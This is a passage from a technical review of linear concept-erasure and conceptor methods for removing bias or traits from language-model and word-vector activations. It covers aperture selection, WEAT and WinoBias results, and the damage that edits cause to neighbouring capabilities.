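None of these rules uses the class labels. LEACE does, and it removes the whole class difference with an edit of 1.5, only slightly larger than the edit the quota rule needs to remove about half of it.

### Sweeping the aperture on behaviour

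The remaining option is to try several apertures and measure the model's behaviour with each. Both steering papers did this, although they used C to strengthen a behaviour rather than the complement of C to remove one.

Postmus and Abreu tested apertures of 0.001, 0.0125, 0.05 and 0.1, each with six gains from 0.5 to 5, at each layer. They scored each combination by how often the model's first output token was correct on tasks such as giving a word's antonym. In GPT-J, an aperture of 0.05 with a gain of 2 was best for every task. In GPT-NeoX, the best gain was 1, and the best aperture was 0.0125 for naming capitals, 0.1 for translating into French and 0.05 for the other tasks. In their main text, they instead recommend 0.1 because it came within 10% of the best aperture in every experiment. Since 0.1 was the largest aperture they tried, a larger one might have done better on the French translation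 task in GPT-NeoX, where 0.1 was best.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used a wider grid in their steering paper, with nine apertures from 0.001 to 10. At each layer of two Gemma-2 models, they chose the combination of aperture and strength with the highest win ratio on 50 prompts. The win ratio is the share of prompts for which a classifier scored the steered output higher on the target quality than the unsteered output. They then tested conceptors on 500 new prompts.

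The results were clearly worse on new prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the best win ratio on 50 prompts was 0.82 for sentiment and 0.74 for political leaning. On the 500 new prompts, the conceptor scored 0.68 and 0.53, where 0.5 means no net effect. Some decline is to be expected when the best setting is chosen from a large grid. With 50 prompts, a win ratio near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the best of many settings with no effect could easily reach 0.65.

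In the same sweep, the numerical settings, including the aperture, mattered less than structural choices such as where in the layer to intervene. The method of applying the filter had a large effect on fluency. Replacing the activation with its filtered version produced degenerate text in 38% of configurations, compared with 13% for blending the two. Scoring only the target behaviour could therefore lead to choosing a setting that produces degenerate text.

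| Work | Aperture | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger, chaotic patterns | 630 to 1,000 | By eye |
| Postmus and Abreu | 0.0125 to 0.1 | Task accuracy |
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, steering paper | Best of nine values from 0.001 to 10 | Win ratio on 50 prompts |
| Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, November paper | α⁻² = tr(R)/d in most geometric tests | Fixed rule |
| Razdan and Balamurugan | 0.05 | Inherited from earlier work |

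### What happened to an inherited aperture

Razdan and Balamurugan's October 2026 study shows what can go wrong when researchers reuse an aperture from another setting. They studied seven traits (sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour) in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they paired each of five instructions that elicit it with each of 20 questions, which gave 100 responses per model. They then averaged the activations over up to 50 tokens of each response.

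They fitted a conceptor C to each set of 100 activations, centred on the set's mean m, and edited activations with

F(h) = m + β(I − C)(h − m).

The gain β rescales the result. Along a direction with variance λ, the full edit multiplies the distance from m by

g = β/(1 + α²λ).

With a gain of β, a direction shrinks only if α²λ is greater than β − 1. With a gain of 1, every direction that varies shrinks. With a gain of 2, a direction shrinks only if α²λ is greater than 1, so the complement alone must shrink it by more than half.

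They used an aperture of α = 0.05 and a gain of β = 2, the best setting for GPT-J in the 2024 paper. But that paper multiplied activations by C, whereas removal multiplies them by I − C. A small aperture makes C shrink everything, so a gain above 1 can restore some of the lost size. The same aperture makes I − C close to the identity, so a gain of 2 nearly doubles every deviation from the mean. The activation scales of the new models and the centring also differed from those in the 2024 paper.

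The result was that all 21 edits, one for each model and trait, enlarged every direction. Even the strongest suppression, for evil in Qwen-1.5B, multiplied the most variable direction by 1.66. Razdan and Balamurugan then recomputed the edits at other apertures, keeping the gain at 2:

| Aperture α | Smallest multiplier in any of the 21 edits | Edits that shrink at least one direction |
|---|---|---|
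| 0.025 | 1.90 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 14 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 21 |

Their results also reveal the aperture that each edit needed. They list the largest eigenvalue c of every conceptor at α = 0.05. The variance of that direction is λ = 400c/(1 − c), because α⁻² = 400, and the complement halves it at α = 1/√λ. For evil in Qwen-1.5B, c = 0.170, which gives λ = 82 and α = 0.11. For optimism in Llama-8B, c = 0.0020, which gives λ = 0.80 and α = 1.1. The same calculation for all 21 conceptors gives:

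| Trait | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Optimism | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| Impoliteness | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| Humour | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
| Apathy | 0.34 | 0.22 | 1.3 |

These are also the apertures at which a gain of 2 exactly cancels the suppression of the strongest direction, which explains the counts in the sweep. Four values lie below 0.2, all 14 Qwen values lie below 0.5, and all seven Llama values lie between 1 and 2. The value depends far more on the model than on the trait, presumably because activations at the chosen Llama layer are much smaller. Before the gain is applied, an aperture of 0.5 would leave 5% of the strongest evil direction in Qwen-1.5B and 90% of it in Llama-8B.

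Halving the strongest direction with the gain kept at 2 requires α²λ = 3. The apertures are then √3 times those in the table, which gives 0.19 for evil in Qwen-1.5B and 1.9 for optimism in Llama-8B.

At every aperture, the edit doubles components along directions that had no variance in the activations used for the fit. In Qwen-1.5B, these make up at least 1,437 of the 1,536 directions. Widening the aperture therefore does not make the whole edit a contraction, which matters for new activations because they can have components along these directions.

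Razdan and Balamurugan measured the conceptor's contribution on activations from questions they had left out of the fit, for four of the seven traits. They divided the size of the change due to C by the size of the change the gain would make without it, a ratio that can't exceed 200%. At α = 0.05 the ratio ranged from 0.1% to 7.8%, so the gain accounted for nearly all of the edit. The range was 1.5% to 55% at α = 0.2 and 53% to 130% at α = 2. They generated text only at α = 0.05, so the comparison across apertures covers only changes in activations and doesn't show which aperture would best suppress a trait.

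### A procedure for choosing α

No rule based on variance alone can find the best aperture for removing a concept, but the variances do show which apertures are worth testing. The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. **Measure the scale.** Fit R at the layer and around the reference point that the edit will use, and find its largest eigenvalue λ. The aperture 1/√λ halves the strongest direction. Repeat this for every model, layer and concept.

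2. **Build the grid from that value.** Multiples of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 leave 80%, 50%, 20%, 6% and 1.5% of the strongest direction. The same multiples then have the same effect on that direction in every model, unlike a fixed grid of apertures. Include α = 0, for which C = 0. Any effect that remains there comes from the centre and the gain.

3. **Start with a gain of 1.** If a different gain is necessary, compute β/(1 + α²λ) for the strongest and weakest directions, and check that the edit shrinks what it is meant to shrink.

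4. **Check new activations before generating text.** Measure how much of the difference between the class means the complement leaves on texts outside the fit. If a wider aperture no longer reduces it, change the fitting examples instead.

5. **Choose on behaviour.** Score the target behaviour, fluency and the abilities that should survive. If the best aperture is at the end of the grid, extend the grid. If several apertures do equally well, take the smallest, because the edit size grows with α when the gain is 1.

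6. **Test the chosen setting on new prompts.** A few hundred are better than 50, since the standard error of a win ratio near 0.5 falls from 7 percentage points with 50 prompts to about 2 with 500.

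## How much of the target behaviour is removed

Removal has reduced measured bias in word vectors and in decisions about people, but the evidence from generated text is much weaker. Conceptor complements lowered standard bias scores for word vectors and for BERT, though not always more than hard projections did. In the one experiment that isolates a conceptor's effect on generated text, Razdan and Balamurugan found no consistent sign that it suppressed the target traits. Hard projections have narrowed gaps between demographic groups in model decisions, but retraining the final classifier can bring back much of the gap.

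### Word vectors

Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, fitted conceptors to lists of gendered words and multiplied word vectors by the complement. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether career words are closer to male names than family words are. For each word w, let s(w) be its average cosine similarity to the male names minus its average similarity to the female names. The effect size is

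d = (mean of s over career words − mean of s over family words) / (standard deviation of s over both).

Zero means no difference, the largest possible value is about 2, and a negative value means that the usual association has reversed.

The table compares conceptors with a hard method that deletes one gender direction, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016. The first two edits use a list of pronouns and similar words. The last column shows the result of using the OR operation to combine three conceptors fitted to different word lists.

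| Test and vectors | Original | Hard projection | Conceptor, one list | Conceptor, three lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or family, GloVe | 1.78 | 1.24 | 0.13 | −0.51 |
| Career or family, Word2Vec | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| Maths or arts, GloVe | 1.09 | −0.53 | 1.04 | −0.48 |
| Maths or arts, Word2Vec | 1.00 | −1.09 | 1.10 | −0.47 |
| Science or arts, GloVe | 1.34 | −0.46 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
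| Science or arts, Word2Vec | 1.16 | −0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Karve and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that conceptors outperform hard debiasing. Their conceptor can be compared with Bolukbasi's hard debiasing in 36 cases, covering three tests, three collections of vectors and four word lists. The conceptor's score was closer to zero in all 12 comparisons for career and family, but in only 9 of the 24 for the other two tests.

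The results depended heavily on the word list. On the maths test with GloVe, the conceptor barely changed the score when fitted to pronouns (1.04) but reversed it when fitted to a longer list of gendered words (−0.52). Another hard baseline, which deleted the first principal component of the word list, left the GloVe career score between 1.74 and 1.86, evidently because the main source of variation in a list of gendered words is not always gender.

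The edit did little harm to the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity. It improved agreement on five of seven datasets for both GloVe and Word2Vec, and on three of seven for fastText. The largest loss was about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

The results for BERT were erratic. Some word lists increased the career score, and the combined conceptor changed the science score from −0.91 to 0.97, a bias of similar size in the opposite direction. Karve and colleagues suggested that the aperture might need tuning or that the word lists might not capture gender properly in BERT.

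The choice of bias measure can also determine which method performs better. *'Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness'* (Schlender and Spanakis, 2020) compared hard debiasing with a conceptor at α = 10, using words associated with Christianity, Islam and Judaism. For Word2Vec, hard debiasing reduced the WEAT score from 0.395 to 0.001, while the conceptor reduced it to 0.171. Hard debiasing also did better on a test that trains a sentiment classifier and compares how negatively it rates the three religions. After conceptor debiasing, terms for Islam went from the most likely to be rated negative to the least likely.

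The conceptor did best on a third measure, the average cosine similarity between religious terms and words for various topics. It reduced this from 0.118 to 0.004, compared with 0.110 for hard debiasing. Schlender and Spanakis recommend conceptors because they did well on all three measures. But the third measure is a poor test of bias because it doesn't compare the religions with each other. If one religion had a similarity of 0.3 to words for violence and another had −0.3, the average would be zero. A filter can also lower the average just by shrinking a direction that most words share.

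### BERT and GPT

*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc, 2022) tested BERT again with better word lists and corrected code. It measured bias with SEAT, a version of WEAT that places the words in simple sentences, and averaged the absolute effect sizes of six gender tests. It measured general language ability with GLUE, a collection of nine tasks. The table includes INLP and also SentenceDebias, which is a hard projection that deletes the first principal component of a gender subspace.

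| Method applied to BERT | Average SEAT effect size | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.620 | 77.7 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 77.8 |
| Conceptor complement | 0.311 | 79.5 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 76.8 |

The conceptor halved the SEAT bias score, while INLP reduced it by two thirds but lost a point on GLUE. The comparison somewhat favours the conceptor, because Yifei and colleagues chose its text corpus and word lists by their SEAT scores. Other settings with the same corpus gave SEAT scores of about 0.35 to 0.40. The conceptor's higher GLUE score probably reflects differences in training, since a linear filter cannot add information.

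The reductions were smaller in the larger models, at 38% in BERT-large, 21% in GPT-2 Large and 11% in GPT-J. The researchers did no tuning for these models and kept the aperture at 1 throughout, so differences in activation scale may explain part of this. It is also unclear how soft their filter was, because the algorithm they print leaves out the division by the number of vectors. This omission is equivalent to multiplying the aperture by the square root of that number. With 10,000 vectors, an aperture of 1 would act like one of 100, and the complement would be much closer to a hard projection.

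Yifei and colleagues acknowledge that SEAT can reveal bias but cannot show that none is left, so they also used WinoBias, which tests whether a model can identify the occupation a pronoun refers to. Half the sentences match gender stereotypes and half contradict them. "Skew" is the difference in score between male and female pronouns, and "stereotype" is the difference in score between the two kinds of sentence.

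| Model | Male, stereotypical | Male, anti-stereotypical | Female, stereotypical | Female, anti-stereotypical | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.4 | 58.9 | 31.8 | 17.0 | 38.3 | 11.2 |
| With conceptor complement | 69.5 | 48.1 | 52.8 | 20.1 | 22.3 | 27.0 |

The conceptor reduced skew mostly by improving the score for female pronouns in stereotypical sentences. The stereotype measure more than doubled, so BERT relied more on gender stereotypes after the edit. Yifei and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable, but stereotyping is what most people would want debiasing to reduce.

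Adding a conceptor complement after every layer and continuing to train the model was more successful. Skew fell to 17.0 and stereotype to 4.1. However, the score for male pronouns in stereotypical sentences dropped from 66.4 to 41.0, and GLUE fell to 76.7. The SEAT score fell from 0.336 before the extra training to a low of 0.280 during it, then rose again, perhaps because the model relearned the bias.

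### Crediting the right part of an edit

A conceptor intervention on generated text often includes more than a conceptor. In the edit that Razdan and Balamurugan used, F(h) = m + β(I − C)(h − m), a fall in sycophancy compared with the unedited model could come from the matrix C, the centre m or the gain β. Setting C to zero leaves

F₀(h) = m + β(h − m),

which at β = 2 equals h + (h − m). This simpler edit pushes each activation away from the sycophantic average, so it might reduce sycophancy by itself. To credit the matrix, one has to compare F with F₀ rather than with the unedited model. A gain of 1 would avoid the problem, because F₀ would then leave the activation unchanged.

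Razdan and Balamurugan compared graded and hard removal of sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy in three models. They used 20 questions for each trait and generated two responses to each question with each method, which gave 480 pairs across the three models. Both responses in a pair used the same question, random seed and centre, and a gain of 2. Only the matrix differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait.

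For three of the traits, the table shows the average score with the matrix minus the average score without it, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean the matrix helped suppress the trait.

| Trait | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5.25 (−2.00 to 13.25) | −4.75 (−13.00 to 2.00) | −1.62 (−4.62 to 1.00) |
| Hallucination | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.75 (−9.25 to 13.25) | 4.50 (−0.50 to 11.75) |
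| Optimism | −0.25 (−6.25 to 5.25) | −0.25 (−3.75 to 3.50) | 1.38 (−1.25 to 4.62) |

All twelve intervals, including those for apathy, contain zero, and the averages have no consistent sign. The matrix could still have an effect, since the interval for sycophancy in Qwen-7B includes a reduction of 13 points.

The text differed in 285 of the 480 pairs. The models chose each word at random according to its probability, so a tiny change in an activation can alter one word and then everything that follows. Different wording is therefore no evidence that the matrix suppresses the trait.

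The choice of judge adds more uncertainty. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rescored a subset of the responses, and its scores correlated strongly with Gemini's (0.89). But on the same five pairs for sycophancy in Qwen-1.5B, the matrix raised the trait by 18 points according to Gemini's scores and lowered it by 10 according to DeepSeek's. A strong correlation across individual responses doesn't guarantee agreement about a small difference between two sets of them. Neither judge was checked against human ratings.

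The result applies only to the aperture that Razdan and Balamurugan used, α = 0.05. At that setting, the gain accounted for nearly all of the edit, so the matrix was likely to have little effect on behaviour. At wider apertures, which they didn't test on generated text, the matrix might suppress the trait or just damage the text.

### Stronger gains and other directions

An earlier part of the study covered all seven traits, with shorter responses and no control for the matrix. Raising the gain from 2 to 3.9 often produced more extreme trait scores, but it also made the text less coherent, and a low trait score means little if the text no longer makes sense. Averaged over the seven traits, the coherence score fell from 87 without an edit to 14 in Qwen-1.5B, from 89 to 69 in Qwen-7B and from 83 to 20 in Llama-8B.

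Subtracting three times the difference between the class averages, which doesn't involve a conceptor, also lowered Llama's coherence, to 28. Multiplying the activations by the conceptor C itself, which was meant to strengthen a trait, reduced coherence to zero for every trait and model.

Razdan and Balamurugan also looked for better directions than the plain difference between the averages. They scored each one by

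S = (b − t)a/100,

where b is the trait score without an edit, t is the score with it and a is the coherence of the edited text. A method therefore has to reduce the trait and keep the text coherent to score well.

- **Fisher's direction** adjusts the difference for variation within each class. It improved S in 2 of 21 settings.
- **A variance-ratio direction** is one along which the trait's activations vary a lot compared with those for other traits. It improved S in 1 of 14 settings, and the score there remained negative, so the trait had still increased.
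- **Purification** removes a ten-dimensional subspace shared between traits from the difference. It gave no consistent improvement.

Fisher's direction is the best linear probe in the two-dimensional example, but it gives poor results here. This fits the earlier finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is not necessarily the best one to edit.

### Other graded edits

In their steering paper, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested selective suppression with 300 multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge. Each question had four answers: one about abortion, one about LGBTQ rights, one about both and one neutral. The filter that keeps abortion and suppresses LGBTQ rights, A AND (NOT B), lowered Gemma-2-2B's probability of choosing the LGBTQ answer from 0.31 to 0.22 and raised its probability of choosing the abortion answer from 0.20 to 0.27.

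Comparing only with the unedited model is again incomplete, because the abortion conceptor alone already raised the probability of the abortion answer to 0.25, and the NOT term added only 0.02. In a similar test meant to keep sentiment and suppress politics, the probability of the political answer stayed close to its original value. These figures also come from the best configuration for each method.

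Shrinking a subspace linked to a bad behaviour can make that behaviour more common. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the 100 to 150 directions along which the difference between sycophantic and honest activations varied most. They multiplied the components in this subspace by β² and the rest of the activation by β. Values of β below 1 made Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B more sycophantic on all three datasets, while values above 1 made them more honest.

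The edit also rescales the rest of the activation, so its effect may not come entirely from changing the subspace. A subspace that distinguishes sycophancy from honesty carries information about both, and shrinking it may weaken honesty more than sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues' method reduced sycophancy by an average of 15.4 percentage points at its best setting. The best settings of the other methods gave average reductions of 13.4 points for example-based prompting, 13.2 for adding a steering vector and 9.6 for a conceptor. Making the conceptor edit stronger didn't reliably reduce sycophancy further. The conceptor baseline used C rather than its complement, so it doesn't test graded removal directly.

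### Hard removal and decisions

There is better evidence that hard removal changes decisions. *LEACE* describes a test on Bias in Bios, the collection of web biographies also used to test INLP. The test erased gender from BERT's final-layer activations, then measured how well a linear classifier could predict professions. The gender gap is again the difference in true positive rates, here taken as a root mean square over all professions.

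| Condition | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Without erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE cut the gap by 58% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it also fell, from 0.87 to 0.39. But after the classifier was refitted to the edited activations, the gap was only 20% smaller than it had been originally.

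The gap compares men and women in the same profession, so this result doesn't contradict the guardedness theorem. LEACE can leave a difference within each profession, as in the earlier table of surgeons and nurses, and a refitted classifier may use it.

The refitted result is the fair one to compare with the 2020 INLP experiment, which also retrained its classifier. INLP nearly halved the gap but lowered accuracy by almost six points, so LEACE preserved more accuracy on the profession task but removed less of the bias.

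Linear erasure also removed only part of the bias in an experiment on DIAL, a fairness dataset. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) measured bias as the difference in how often the groups received each prediction. LEACE, a linear method, reduced this difference from 0.26 to 0.17 with almost no loss of accuracy. A nonlinear method called FaRM reduced it to 0.06 but lost about two percentage points of accuracy.

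The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks are closer to the way people use language models. Their edit worked on real CVs even though they had found the race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios. It also reduced bias when the CV stated no race but mentioned membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions. In settings that were already unbiased, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points, so it did not remove the gap simply by making the model accept or reject everyone.

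### Hard removal during text generation

Erasing a concept can also stop a model from giving usable answers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used LEACE to remove information about the spoken words from two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.3% on every task. In Ultravox, erasing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points on a news classification task and 1.5 on a sentiment task.

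The random control shows that the erased directions mattered. But a model that guessed between positive and negative sentiment would be right about half the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models stopped giving valid answers, a more drastic result than losing one kind of information.

How much of the behaviour is removed also depends on the layer. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) proposes a hard projection just before the model computes the probabilities of the next token. At every step, the method whitens the activation, sets the harmful dimensions to zero and reverses the whitening. No later layer can rebuild the concept within that step, but the model can still recover the concept from the words it has already written.

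No study appears to compare a conceptor complement with a hard projection on the same generated behaviour. Razdan and Balamurugan tested LEACE and INLP only with probes, and Chen and colleagues included no hard projection. The closest study is *Centered Ablation* (2026), which varies the strength of a single-direction edit from half to slightly more than full removal and evaluates the resulting text. It compares partial with complete removal along one direction, but does not test whether giving many directions different multipliers works better.

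## Damage to nearby capabilities and ways to limit it

Removing one concept usually weakens others, because concepts share directions. Deleting all of one concept's directions reduces a neighbouring concept's squared length by a fraction equal to their overlap. A graded filter can remove less of the neighbour, but it can also remove more, because it shrinks every direction along which the activations used to fit it vary. Some newer methods limit the damage by specifying what the edit must preserve.

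### The cost of hard removal

Suppose that concepts A and B each have k perpendicular directions of length one, which form the columns of the matrices U_A and U_B. Hard removal of A multiplies activations by I − U_AU_Aᵀ. By Pythagoras, a direction u of B then keeps a squared length of 1 − ‖U_Aᵀu‖². Averaging over B's k directions gives

average squared length kept = 1 − ‖U_AᵀU_B‖²/k = 1 − overlap.

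The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide.

In their paper on the geometry of conceptors, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the overlap between the 20 leading conceptor directions for sentiment, depression and political leaning, averaged over layers. The table converts their figures into the share of squared length that one concept would keep after hard removal of another.

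| Model | Sentiment and depression | Sentiment and politics | Depression and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.9% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.8% | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 77.9% | 96.5% | 95.8% |

Removing sentiment would leave 66.8–77.9% of depression, while removing political leaning would leave 81.8–96.5% of sentiment or depression. Sentiment and depression overlapped the most in all 168 combinations of model and layer.

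Two random sets of 20 directions in d dimensions would overlap by 20/d on average, which is under 1% in these models. Even the smallest measured overlap, 3.5% in OLMo, is about seven times the random average. Some of this overlap may have little to do with meaning, because the leading directions of any two sets of sentences probably reflect things that vary in all text, such as topic. The overlap with directions fitted to neutral sentences would be a stricter baseline.

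The identity also gives all of B's directions equal weight. Suppose B has variance 9 along one direction and 1 along another, and A contains only the first. The average loss under the identity is 50%, but B loses 90% of its variance. Lost length also does not translate directly into lost ability. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that effects on meaning need separate tests.

### The cost of a graded filter

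Let a conceptor C have eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and eigenvalues c₁, c₂, … For a direction u of length one, let qᵢ be the share of its squared length that lies along vᵢ. The complement keeps

‖(I − C)u‖² = Σ (1 − cᵢ)² qᵢ.

Hard removal of the first k eigenvectors keeps the sum of qᵢ over all the others. The graded filter therefore keeps more than the hard one if

Σ over i ≤ k of (1 − cᵢ)² qᵢ > Σ over i > k of cᵢ(2 − cᵢ) qᵢ.

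The left side is what the filter keeps along the directions that hard removal would delete, and the right side is what it removes from all other directions. Strong suppression makes the left side tiny, since a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps only 1% of its squared length. The right side adds up quickly because even an eigenvalue of 0.1 removes 19% of the squared length along a direction.

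For example, suppose a concept has 70% of its squared length along v₁ and 30% along v₂. A neighbouring concept has 10% along v₁, 30% along v₂ and 60% along v₃. The activations used for fitting have variance 9 along v₁ and 1 along v₂, and the aperture is 1.

| Edit | Concept left | Neighbour kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete v₁ | 30% | 90% |
| Delete v₁ and v₂ | 0% | 60% |
| Complement, if the variance along v₃ is 0.01 | 8% | 66% |
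| Complement, if the variance along v₃ is 1 | 8% | 23% |

When the fitting texts vary little along v₃, the graded filter is a compromise between the two hard projections. But if they also vary substantially along v₃, perhaps because they cover several topics, the filter removes most of the neighbour's length without weakening the concept any further.

The running example, x₁ = z + a and x₂ = a + b, shows the same problem. The direction (0, 1) carries no information about z by itself. Mean projection leaves it intact and removes (1, 0), the difference between the classes. At α = 1, the conceptor complement keeps 16% of the squared length of each direction, so it damages (0, 1) as much as (1, 0).

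The complement can also change real activations a lot. It subtracts Cx from an activation x, so the share of squared length that the conceptor C keeps is also the size of the complement's edit. For political stance, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that a conceptor with 20 directions kept about 52% of the squared distance between a held-out tweet's activation and the centre, averaged over five models. Projecting onto the single line through the class means kept 24%. Applying the complement would therefore make an edit more than twice as large, in squared length, as deleting that line.

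### A limit on clean removal

When concepts are entangled, no method can avoid the damage completely. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a lower bound for removing concepts from image generators:

error on neighbours ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Here κ measures how entangled the target is with its neighbours, ε measures how far the erasure falls short of perfect, and L is a constant. Perfect erasure (ε = 0) therefore causes an error of at least κ/L. Thirteen tested methods were consistent with the bound, but this only means that none had an error below it, and all of them may do more damage than necessary.

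*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies how much information can survive perfect erasure. It constructs a function that guarantees such erasure under the assumption that activations take a finite number of values. The distribution of these values may be hard to estimate from a small sample.

### Damage in the part-of-speech experiments

*LEACE* repeated the original amnesic-probing experiment, which erased information about 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT and measured how well the model then predicted words. The LEACE method deleted 17 of the layer's 768 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 in 20 rounds, but a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

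INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Someone using only INLP would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT relies on parts of speech. The random control wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because it deleted only 18 directions and so couldn't show what deleting 360 would do by itself.

The scrubbing experiment erased the tags at every layer of larger models, including the open Pythia family. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

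| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Spectral removal | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Given the same activations, spectral removal at full rank deletes the same directions as LEACE, so its extra error must come from how it replaces the deleted components. It ignores correlations between coordinates and sets the deleted components to zero instead of their average.

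LEACE does not look especially precise in Pythia either. In three of the four Pythia models tested, the error after LEACE was higher than the token-frequency predictor's. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so the edit probably disrupted other information too.

### Preserving covariance with a task

LEACE picks the smallest edit that removes the concept, without regard to what the model is for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* introduces SPLICE, which adds a second condition. If Σ_xz is the covariance of the activations with the concept and Σ_xy their covariance with the labels of a task, SPLICE is the smallest edit for which

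PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

The concept loses all of its covariance with the activations while the task keeps all of its own, which is possible only if the two share no direction of covariance.

In the running example, suppose the task is to read the shared noise a, whose covariance with the two coordinates is (1, 1). The edit has to send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged, and only one matrix does both.

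| Method | Edited activation | Edit size | Squared length of the task covariance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 62.5% |
| SPLICE | (x₂, x₂) | 2 | 100% |

All three outputs contain only x₂, so a retrained linear classifier can adjust its weights to make up for the differences between them. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information* proves that this holds for any two projections that delete the same directions, provided the retraining is unregularised and the loss has a unique minimum. The choice of projection matters when the later layers are fixed or when retraining penalises large weights.

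The main test with fixed layers used Llama models and prompts about people with various jobs. It measured how strongly two properties of the job title raised the odds of *he* over *she* as the next word. The properties were stereotype (high for *plumber*) and factual gender (high for *waiter*, low for *waitress*). Each figure is the factor by which a one-unit increase in either property multiplies the odds, so 1 means no effect.

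| Edit | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Factual gender, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Factual gender, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Spectral removal | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Every method removed the effect of the stereotype and slightly reversed it. SPLICE left the strongest effect of factual gender, but that effect grew by more than half in Llama 2 7B and shrank by almost a third in Llama 3 8B. When SPLICE edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factor for factual gender rose to 78, about five times its original value. SPLICE keeps a covariance constant at the edited layer, which evidently isn't enough to preserve the model's behaviour.

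In a test on photographs, the task was to remove smiling from the raw pixels while preserving whether the person wore glasses. SPLICE exaggerated the glasses feature by darkening the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightening it for people without.

This exaggeration should be worst when the concept and the task are strongly correlated. In an experiment on biographies, 90% of the men and 10% of the women in the training data were professors. LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task covariance, and spectral removal kept 0.1%. To restore the full length, SPLICE has to stretch everything LEACE leaves in that direction, including noise, by a factor of 1/√0.07, or nearly four.

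Even so, after regularised retraining, SPLICE gave higher accuracy than the other two methods on test data in which gender and profession were unrelated. The advantage grew with the correlation in the training data and vanished as the regularisation weakened, as the theorem predicts. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where the correlation is weaker, SPLICE made almost no difference. Without retraining, profession accuracy was 81.1% with both SPLICE and LEACE, compared with 81.3% before the edit.

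SPLICE also did worse on WinoBias as it edited more layers of Llama 2 7B. That task has 40 possible professions, so the edit may have had too many directions to preserve.

### Protecting a list of concepts

When labels for a task aren't available, a developer may still be able to name some concepts that should survive. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) introduce CARE, which takes this approach for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. CARE edits the vectors that carry the content of the prompt into the image. An earlier method, AdaVD, deletes the direction t recorded for the target, such as a particular celebrity, but t also contains structure that the target shares with other concepts, such as the general features of a face.

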